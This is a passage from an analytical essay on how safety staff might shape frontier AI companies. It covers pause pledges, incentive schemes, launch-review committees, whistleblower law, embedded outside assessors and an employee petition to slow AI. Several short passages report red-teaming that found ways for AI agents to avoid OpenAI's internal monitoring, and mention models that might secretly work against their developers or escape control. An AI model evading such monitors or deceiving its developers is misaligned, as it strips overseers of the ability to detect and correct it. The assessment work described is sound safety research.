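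Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but it did so openly, publishing both the new policy and its reasons. The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. In October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) assessed a leaked AI bill that the company had drafted. He found it stronger than the main bill in Congress in some ways and weaker in others, and thought passing it might be no better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. He also described Anthropic's safety culture as "relatively strong" but still considered it inadequate.

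Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct reply to the statement, but twelve days later Amodei defended the company's general approach in his essay. He wrote that the company had surely made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he now wanted the industry to slow down.

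### A delayed model

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from teams that advance its models' capabilities, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

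This is some of the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders behave differently. If the company was three months ahead of its closest competitor, six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. Moving 100 people also matters, because they are about 4% of a workforce of 2,500 and a larger share of the technical staff. The company slowed down even though its new policy had no rule requiring it to.

There are reasons for caution, since the delay was short and came after months of criticism. The share price rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so the delay may also have cost shareholders little. OpenAI announced a similar step with its next flagship model a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared (Deutscher 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Sam Altman has no background in safety research,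 so such a decision apparently doesn't require one. But OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, in which case Anthropic's leaders influenced both companies.

### Competition, changed views or better policy

Anthropic made the promise to pause in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, with many of the same leaders in place both times. Three explanations for the reversal are plausible, and each has different implications for safety staff who hope to change a company by rising to senior roles.

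One explanation is that competition forces any leader to act in much the same way. The reasons Anthropic gave support this, and so do the two remaining promises to delay, which both depend on what competitors do. The chief executive of Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor. However, since October 2024 the policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, so the company could have kept the rest of its promise and used this exception when needed.

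If competition was the main reason, Anthropic should accept strict limits once they also apply to its competitors. In June 2026 it supported a pause on the condition that several leading developers in several countries also stopped (Fortune, 2026). In November Amodei called for the government to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. The best test would be whether Anthropic supports a specific bill that would delay one of its own models.

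The leaders' views may also have shifted. Since 2023 they have gained large fortunes on paper and spent years among colleagues who believe in building advanced AI. Amodei denies that his basic strategy has changed, and Hubinger's estimate suggests that at least some senior staff are as worried as ever. The company's decisions could also have changed without anyone changing their mind. Karnofsky, for example, argued for the new policy but was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises.

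Internal documents from 2023 and 2026 could show whether the same people now think the risks are smaller or are willing to accept larger ones. It would also help to know what the members of Anthropic's trust advised in February, because they have no financial stake in the company. If the trust's members supported the change as strongly as the founders did, money is less likely to explain it.

The third possibility is that the new policy is better. Karnofsky thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has similar doubts about binding promises, and he has no stake in defending Anthropic's decision. There is also some early evidence that the goals motivate people. Anthropic planned to build a system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished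 in October 2026, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But the company set this goal and judged the result itself.

This explanation accounts for only part of the change. If tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company has good reason to write better tests or to require a broader argument that the model is safe, but it could still promise to pause when nobody can make that argument. Anthropic therefore has to rely on its argument about competition to defend dropping the promise.

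Researchers could compare the two policies by looking for models that Anthropic released after February 2026 but would have had to hold back under the old rules. If there are none, the change has made little practical difference so far. If there are any, outside experts could judge whether those models' safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic's Risk Reports may eventually provide more direct evidence of whether its leaders' views have changed. If the company decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because competitors' models are just as dangerous, it must explain this in the report, and both the board and the trust must approve. This explanation would show that the leaders accepted a risk they would otherwise have refused. If they released a similar model but described the same level of risk as acceptable in itself, it would be more likely that their views had changed.

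## Company policies and laws meant to strengthen safety staff

Most safety staff did not found their company, so their standing depends partly on its rules. Since 2024, companies and governments have adopted several policies and laws that might help. A few reward prevention or give someone the power to delay a launch. Others protect employees who object, or bring in outsiders who can check the company's claims about its models.

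### Security in Microsoft's reviews and pay

The clearest attempt by a large technology company to reward prevention is in cybersecurity rather than AI safety. In April 2024 a US government review board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, after hackers linked to China broke into officials' email accounts. The next month Microsoft (2024) announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards its security goals, and that security would also count in hiring.

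That summer Microsoft extended the idea to all staff. GeekWire reported that security would join two existing "core priorities" in employees' performance reviews, which take place two or three times a year. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says "Security is our No. 1 priority"*, employees' efforts on security would affect their promotions, raises and bonuses.

Microsoft did not say how much security would count. Suppose one engineer scores 9 out of 10 for product work and 5 for security, while a more careful colleague scores 7 and 10. If security makes up 10% of the total, the first engineer scores higher overall, 8.6 to 7.3. The colleague scores higher only if security makes up more than about 29%.

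Microsoft also appointed deputy chief information security officers for all its engineering divisions and made them jointly responsible for its cyber risk. These new senior posts may have done more for security specialists than the reviews did, because they put people responsible for security near the top of each division. The reviews apply to everyone, so they reward a product engineer who writes safer code as much as a specialist.

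The reported results mostly describe activity. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* confirmed that every Microsoft employee had a security measure in their review and that 50,000 had taken part in the company's security training. Neither fact shows that careful engineers were promoted faster or that Microsoft became harder to attack. In July 2025 hackers used flaws in its SharePoint software to break into servers at hundreds of organisations, though the flaws may have predated the new incentives.

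The only known effect on an executive's pay came in 2024, when Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked the board to cut his cash bonus because of the security failures. The board roughly halved the bonus to $5.2 million, which reduced his total pay by about 6%, to about $79 million. He made the request before the new pay rule had been in force for a full year.

Microsoft does not appear to have published anything on how the measure has affected promotions, and it is unclear how much weight managers give it in late 2026.

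No leading AI company appears to have published a similar rule for AI safety. One difficulty is finding something to measure. A team that looks for unprecedented dangers could count how many planned tests it finished before a launch, though managers might then care more about finishing tests than about designing good ones. Based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a company could instead reward launches less, which would require no measure of safety. For example, it could choose not to penalize a product manager for a launch delay caused by a safety test, so that safety staff would be less of a threat to their colleagues' promotions.

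### Bank pay rules and the EU code

Bank regulators tackled a different pay problem, in which risk staff profit from the deals they are supposed to check. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, issued principles and standards on pay at large financial firms. They require staff who control risk to be independent, have enough authority and receive pay that does not depend on the businesses they oversee. Their pay must also be high enough to attract qualified people, and firms should judge them mainly on how well they do their own job.

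Under these rules, the head of a trading desk should not decide the bonus of the risk officer who checks its trades, and the bonus should not rise because the desk had a profitable year. The standards also call for firms to hold back a large part of senior executives' bonuses, usually 40–60%, for at least three years. If a deal goes wrong in that time, the executive can lose some of the money.

The Financial Stability Board cannot enforce its standards, but national regulators have written them into their own rules. The standards' effect on risk is uncertain. Ellul and Yerramilli found no detectable change in a bank's tail risk when its risk officer's relative pay rose, but they studied the level of pay, mostly before the standards existed. The standards could make a career in risk more attractive, because a good risk officer should not have to move to a trading desk to earn a good salary,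 though they do not say that banks should promote risk staff.

The closest equivalent for AI is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it meets its obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

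The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those that could cause harm on a very large scale. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the code gives examples of what this might involve:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can question decisions about risk.
- People who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that do not push them towards a favourable answer.
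- Anonymous surveys find that staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds staff every year of its policy on protecting whistleblowers.
- Nobody suffers for giving the authorities information about serious risks.

The third example comes closest to the bank rules but is much vaguer. The Financial Stability Board specifies what should not affect a risk officer's pay and how the firm should judge the officer's work. The code does not specify who sets a safety researcher's bonus, and because the items on its list are only examples, a company could rely on the others instead. In some respects the code goes further than the bank pay rules, which include nothing like an anonymous staff survey.

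The code is more specific about who should be responsible for what. It describes an arrangement that a company can adopt to show that it has divided responsibilities properly. A board committee or independent body oversees how the company handles risk, and the executives in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run research or product development. Internal auditors or a similar group check whether the system works.

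This could affect who joins senior leadership, because it creates an executive post for someone who does not run research or products. Some existing arrangements do not seem to fit it. Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety at OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan was both Responsible Scaling Officer and chief science officer at Anthropic, though either company may have given the monitoring duty to someone else. The code also does not require the person to have worked on safety before, so a lawyer or an accountant could hold the post.

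Even a strict version of the bank rule would leave safety staff at an AI company with one conflict of interest. A large bank has many businesses, so a risk officer can own shares in the bank without depending much on any one trading desk. An AI company may earn most of its money from a single family of models. If a head of safety holds $10 million in shares and delaying a launch cuts the share price by 2%, that person loses $200,000. The company could instead pay safety staff more in cash, or make them wait several years before selling their shares, so that a harm discovered late would also cost them money.

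The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models in August 2026, and companies that break them can face fines. It does not appear to have published any findings on risk culture or staff incentives, so the effect of the code's provisions on both is still unmeasured.

### Who can stop a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI has two bodies that review the safety of new models before release. The lower one, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of senior employees from different parts of the company. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the company's leadership appoints them for one-year terms. They examine the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and recommend safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and can reject their advice.

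The group's members therefore advise the people who appointed them, and who may also decide their pay and promotion. In April 2025 OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models, the first launch under that version of the framework. The group found that neither had reached the "High" level that would require stronger safeguards. Three months later, OpenAI treated a new AI agent as "High" for biological risks and added safeguards before releasing it, though it lacked firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The framework can therefore change how OpenAI launches a product, but there is no publicly known case in which the group told the leadership to stop and the leadership refused.

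A seat on the group can at least give a safety specialist, such as its former chair Sandhini Agarwal, a recognised role in launch decisions.

The higher body is the Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, not employees. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with the power only to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, Fortune (2024) reported that he was leaving the committee and that it would gain the authority to delay launches.

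Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former top lawyer at Sony. In an interview in Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee dealt with all kinds of safety and security issues, not just threats to human existence. It could stop the release of a model that might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or a chatbot that harmed people's mental health.

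It is less clear whether the committee can act alone. Fortune said it could stop a release, but OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". The difference could matter a great deal if the other directors disagreed with the committee.

There is no public record of the committee blocking a launch. In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. It is also not publicly known whether the committee, the advisory group or the executives decided to shelve the new version of Astra in the autumn of 2026.

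The committee's power to block a release can have an effect even if the committee never uses it. A team that expects the committee to refuse a model with weak safeguards may improve the safeguards before the meeting. But outsiders would also see no blocked releases if the committee approved everything. OpenAI could help them tell the difference by publishing how many releases the committee delayed or allowed only with conditions each year, even without naming the models.

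The committee also needs good information. According to OpenAI's 2024 description, company leaders brief it on the tests, so a safety researcher who disagrees with those leaders must find another way to reach the directors. How often the committee meets may also matter. In their study of banks, Aebi and colleagues estimated that risk committees helped only when they met at least six or seven times a year. OpenAI does not appear to publish how often its committee meets.

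The committee gives safety staff a potential ally above the chief executive, but it does not promote any of them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is more directly involved in launch decisions, though both people known to have held that post were founders.

### Reporting channels and SB 53

Internal reporting channels let an employee who thinks a launch is dangerous raise the concern with someone other than their manager, who may want the launch to go ahead. How well these channels work depends on whether staff know about them and trust them, and campaigners have found that many do not.

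California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires better channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include many of the safety staff at the leading companies.

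Such an employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers dangers such as help with biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. The employee does not have to show that the dangerous activity is illegal, which is important for foresight work because many possible harms from AI break no existing law until they happen.

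The larger companies must also let these employees report anonymously. They must tell the employee every month what they are doing about the report, and inform their officers and directors at least every three months. A concern about catastrophic risk should therefore reach the board even if the employee's manager would have ignored it.

The employee can sue if the company punishes them. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Putting this burden on the company helps employees because the company holds most of the records.

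SB 53's special protections would probably not cover a capabilities researcher such as Jacob Coxon, though other employment laws might help. They also don't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had disputed dealings with outside safety groups, which the law would probably not have protected.

European law is broader in some ways. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects workers whatever their job, and lets them go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act. But it protects reports about breaches of the law, so it may be less useful to someone worried about a danger that no rule covers.

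It is too early to judge SB 53, and no court appears to have ruled on a claim under its whistleblower rules. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of employees' reports each year. A small number of reports could mean either that companies are safe or that staff are afraid to report problems.

A law of this kind mainly protects people who object. It could stop a manager from openly denying someone a promotion as punishment, but retaliation would be much harder to prove if the manager had come to think of the person as difficult. The law also does nothing for a safety researcher who never complains but whose manager undervalues their work.

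### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside assessors can examine a company's models without depending on the company for their careers. They used to do most of their testing on finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which assessors can learn only from inside the company.

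Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and on September 12, 2026, Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. He said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House agreement in which companies promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it does not appear to carry legal penalties.

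The October dismissals, which OpenAI blamed on breaches of its rules, came two days after the signing. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals showed the weakness of voluntary promises, because a company can share what it likes and hide the rest.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate disputes. It recommended that assessments cover how a company monitors its AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended. The next day, OpenAI published its own principles for assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before assessors published them.

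On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and passages from OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
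|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring systems | Access to the model at several stages and to records of that run; second assessment agreed only provisionally |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
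| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published |

The most detailed public terms are Transluce's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce controls the rest of the report and can tell readers which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

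For safety staff, the most useful term may be that the Safety and Security Committee receives Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. The directors will therefore hear from someone who does not report to the chief executive. If an internal tester has been warning about a weakness that Transluce also finds, the outside report could make the warning much harder to ignore.

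Critics object most to the limits on contact with employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation.

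Apollo also needs corroboration before it can publish what employees tell it. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo must find independent evidence or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can only report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in stopping assessors from publishing rumours, but an engineer who has just seen three colleagues dismissed may not want to tell Apollo about a problem if the company will hear about it.

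OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

At least two of the assessors accept that the access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, though it expects to agree on a fuller assessment for early 2027. In December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded assessment. Mowshowitz thought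 OpenAI might well have kept its promise under the White House agreement but had not kept Altman's stronger one. He still welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it.

The new assessments have not yet produced results, but an earlier exercise suggests what they could achieve. METR (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that two researchers, one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they started. OpenAI has since written in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as Astra. It may have planned to do so anyway, but the evidence of a change in practice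 is stronger here than for most of the other measures.

It is not known whether outside assessors help or harm the careers of a company's own safety staff. An internal tester praised in a public report could show it to a promotion committee. But managers could also credit outsiders with finding a problem that their own staff had reported months earlier. People also move between the two groups. Mikita Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo before he worked at OpenAI. An assessor who hopes to work at a company has a reason not to annoy it. OpenAI's rules for the programme include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Cooling-off periods normally make people wait before they move between an assessor and the company it has assessed.

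## The case for and against joining a company to influence it

People who want to make AI safer can work for an outside assessor, a government institute or a university instead of an AI company. Some still choose a company because they hope to change it from inside. Others think this almost never works and that the company is more likely to change the employee.

### The advice to join

80,000 Hours published its guide to working at the leading AI companies in June 2023 and substantially rewrote it in 2024. It said events in the intervening year had made it more worried about these jobs, though it still thought some people should take them. The new version, whose overall recommendation is "it's complicated", sets out both sides more fully, lists more alternatives and suggests how people who join can protect their judgement.

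The guide's main argument for joining is the work itself. Safety researchers inside a company can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and people who write safety policies can talk to the staff who will have to follow them. As a secondary benefit, an employee can become part of the company's "conscience" by discussing risks with colleagues, complaining internally or resigning, especially if the company is small. The guide warns that this will often make no difference and could backfire. It says wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there.

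The advice also depends on the job. Most jobs, from training larger models to sales and fundraising, mainly help the company build powerful AI sooner. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding them unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders.

Applicants would need to recheck some of the guide's judgements about companies. It describes Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as a prominent sceptic of AI safety. In July 2026 Shengjia Zhao, by then Meta AI's chief scientist, signed a petition for the means to slow AI down.

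### The case against

Critics on forums where safety-minded people discuss their careers think joining a company to influence it is an out-of-date plan. They argue that a new employee might have influenced the culture of a small laboratory, but not that of a company with thousands of employees, investors to satisfy and competitors to beat. Employees who raise too many objections lose their colleagues' goodwill, and companies may share their most sensitive information only with senior staff. According to these critics, safety staff mainly help a company look responsible while it builds ever larger models.

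Some of them add that people tend to overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. Not everyone in a company can influence others more than others influence them, because each time one person changes a mind, someone else's mind is changed. A new employee is also outnumbered by colleagues who mostly believe in the company's plans.

Defenders reply that a company's decisions depend on the beliefs of the people in it, and that outside research is of little use unless someone inside understands and applies it. They add that if the stakes are as high as both sides believe, even a tiny improvement in the odds of a good outcome would justify a career at the company. Critics answer that the same employee may also speed up the company's work, and that even a tiny increase in danger could cancel the benefit. Nobody can measure either effect well enough to settle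 the disagreement.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by someone who had accepted a job on a company's safety team, argues that an employee may be able to shift a team's views on safety, but that changing the whole organisation is probably far harder than applicants think. How much influence an employee can have varies between companies and between jobs in the same company. The essay lists more reasons against joining than for, even though its author had a reason to find the arguments for joining persuasive.

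### Does influence require rank?

Much safety work does not require rank. A researcher who finds a reliable way to detect deception can make a model safer without becoming a director. Rank matters more to someone who wants to influence company decisions, such as when to launch a model. Several responsible-AI staff told interviewers that colleagues listened to them because they were senior. 80,000 Hours thinks a high performer's suggestions for change carry more weight, so it advises people to spend almost all their working time doing their job well.

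Several things have to go right for someone to influence a company by rising to a senior role. Suppose a recruit has a 10% chance of reaching such a role before the company makes its most important decisions, a 50% chance of still holding the same views by then, and a 50% chance of being able to change those decisions from that role. The plan then has a 2.5% chance of success. Someone might accept those odds if the decisions were important enough, but they would also have spent years helping the company grow.

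80,000 Hours tells people to be ready to quit, which makes it even harder to gain influence by rising to a senior post. People who would resign on principle are less likely to be there when such a post becomes vacant. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that some objections could hurt a person's chances of advancement, which gives anyone who wants a senior post a reason to stay quiet.

### Do beliefs survive promotion and equity?

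The essay by the new recruit suggests that, as a rough rule, people's views move towards the middle of what they read and hear every day. Suppose a recruit thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, while colleagues put it at 5%. If the recruit closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year, the estimate falls by only 1.5 percentage points in the first year, which the recruit could easily put down to new evidence. The estimate is about 14% after five years and about 10% after ten.

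The colleagues might be right, since they know more about the models than most outsiders do. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. But it warns that employees are a selected group who believe in the company's decisions, so even honest colleagues can give a new recruit a biased picture.

Equity also gives employees a financial reason to be optimistic. In the essay, the new recruit worries most about this effect on the people who make the key launch decisions. Promotion could therefore make the problem worse, because it often brings both more equity and more power. The recruit thinks the problem is smaller at Google and Meta, whose shares trade publicly, than at companies whose staff can rarely sell their shares. Anthropic's stock-market listing should eventually make selling easier for its employees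 too.

Some people have clearly kept their beliefs after joining an AI company, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. But people who gradually stop worrying have little reason to announce it, so outsiders hear mostly about those who did not change.

A better test would be to ask safety staff for their estimates when they join and every year afterwards, even if they leave. Asking researchers at non-profits the same questions would help show how much of any change came from the company and how much from new evidence about AI. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Some forum commenters suggest that recruits write down in advance what would make them resign.

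### Who takes a refused job?

Many people defend taking a job at an AI company by saying that someone less careful would otherwise get it. Suppose a company wants to hire a tester. Its first choice would find ten serious faults a year and its second choice would find eight, so hiring the first choice means that two more faults are found, not ten. At an outside assessor, the first choice would find five a year and the second would find four. The total number of faults found depends on who, if anyone, fills each job.

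| First choice's decision | What happens to the other job | Faults found in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the company | Second choice joins the assessor | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Joins the company | Assessor's job stays empty | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Joins the assessor | Company hires the second choice | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Joins the assessor | Company's job stays empty | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Joining the company is better if its job would otherwise stay empty, or if the runner-up would take the assessor's job. It is worse if the company would hire the runner-up and the assessor would find nobody else. Applicants rarely know which is true. 80,000 Hours says safety roles can be very hard to fill, while the new recruit writes in the essay that far more people want to join these teams than the companies can hire. Both could be right if many people apply but few are good enough.

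The example also leaves out how careful each person is. The second choice for a safety job is probably safety-minded too, so the claim that a replacement would be less careful is more plausible for capabilities jobs. But in those jobs, being better at the work can do more harm. Suppose the first choice would do ten units of work that makes AI more dangerous, and the second choice would do eight. If the first choice is a careful person and takes the job, they add two units of danger, so they make the world safer only if they prevent more than two by raising concerns.

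80,000 Hours does not think the replacement argument, that someone else would do the job anyway, is strong. A job offer suggests that the applicant would do the work better than the next person. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably increases the total amount of work done. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong moral case against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it.

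It quotes an anonymous adviser who was less worried. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so the adviser reasoned that one more person would increase capabilities work by only 1/6,000. This assumes that every researcher has an average effect, but a leading company's recruits probably have much more.

The companies could test the replacement argument with their own hiring records, which should show how interviewers rated the second-choice candidate and how long a post stayed empty after the first choice turned it down.

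### Bargaining power without rank

The Brookings essay argues that staff who are hard to replace can put pressure on a company without holding senior posts. Specialists take years to train, so a laboratory that loses many at once cannot quickly replace them. The essay suggests that employees could use this power to elect a representative to the board or set up works councils, which advise executives in some countries.

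One person who resigns has much less power than a group. The essay acknowledges that people, often with similar ideas, will replace those who leave over a company's direction. Staff may also use their power for purposes other than safety. Their best-known success was Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, which reversed the decision to fire him that Ilya Sutskever of the Superalignment team had backed.

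Employees have also organised around particular issues. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. OpenAI had already dropped its own terms by then, so the letter cannot have caused that change. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging resistance to US military pressure to loosen limits on AI use (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

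*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a case in which staff got their way. This is direct evidence that employees can have influence without senior positions, but it does not show that a junior safety researcher could do the same alone. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) likewise describes a movement led by elite researchers, whom companies would find hardest to replace.

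### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The petition therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not call for an immediate slowdown.

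Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures at the launch, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The table shows an early count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark |
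| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, Mark Chen, Saachi Jain |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Anca Dragan, Jasjeet Sekhon |

The OpenAI total later reached 394, according to Korbak and colleagues' letter. The percentages are rough because LinkedIn may include former staff and people who list the wrong employer. If Anthropic's workforce was closer to Fore's figure of just over 2,500, about a fifth of its staff had signed. Meta's signatories included its chief scientist, but Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

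Many of the best-known signatories lead capabilities work. Neither Chen nor Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, rose through safety research. Safety staff therefore did not have to fill the top posts for senior leaders to support being able to slow AI down.

The petition is weaker evidence that staff can force leaders to act against their own wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of these two companies probably took little risk by signing.

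The public list of signatories may still have made it easier for employees to speak. An employee who worries privately may say nothing because they assume their colleagues disagree, and a public list shows everyone how many others are worried. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to create this common knowledge. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

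Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, welcomed the petition but thought it played down the danger. He would have preferred it to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares about the danger but thought the petition would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop".

### What happened afterwards

The day after the petition appeared, Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI development. In September he told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, perhaps together with other companies. 金融界's *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, adds that OpenAI said it had recently slowed some model development and paused some internal training for safety reasons.

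On September 12, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed and said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Both companies made promises to outside evaluators on the same day, and Anthropic promised permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

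In October, Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, which stressed how hard it would be to get all the leading developers to agree. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explained that Amodei's November essay proposed legislation, including a speed limit on self-improving AI systems. Anthropic also delayed training its next model.

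These changes followed the petition, but they have other plausible causes. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only about a week before the petition appeared. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which drew more than 150 million views, came out the same week as Altman's September staff meeting. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

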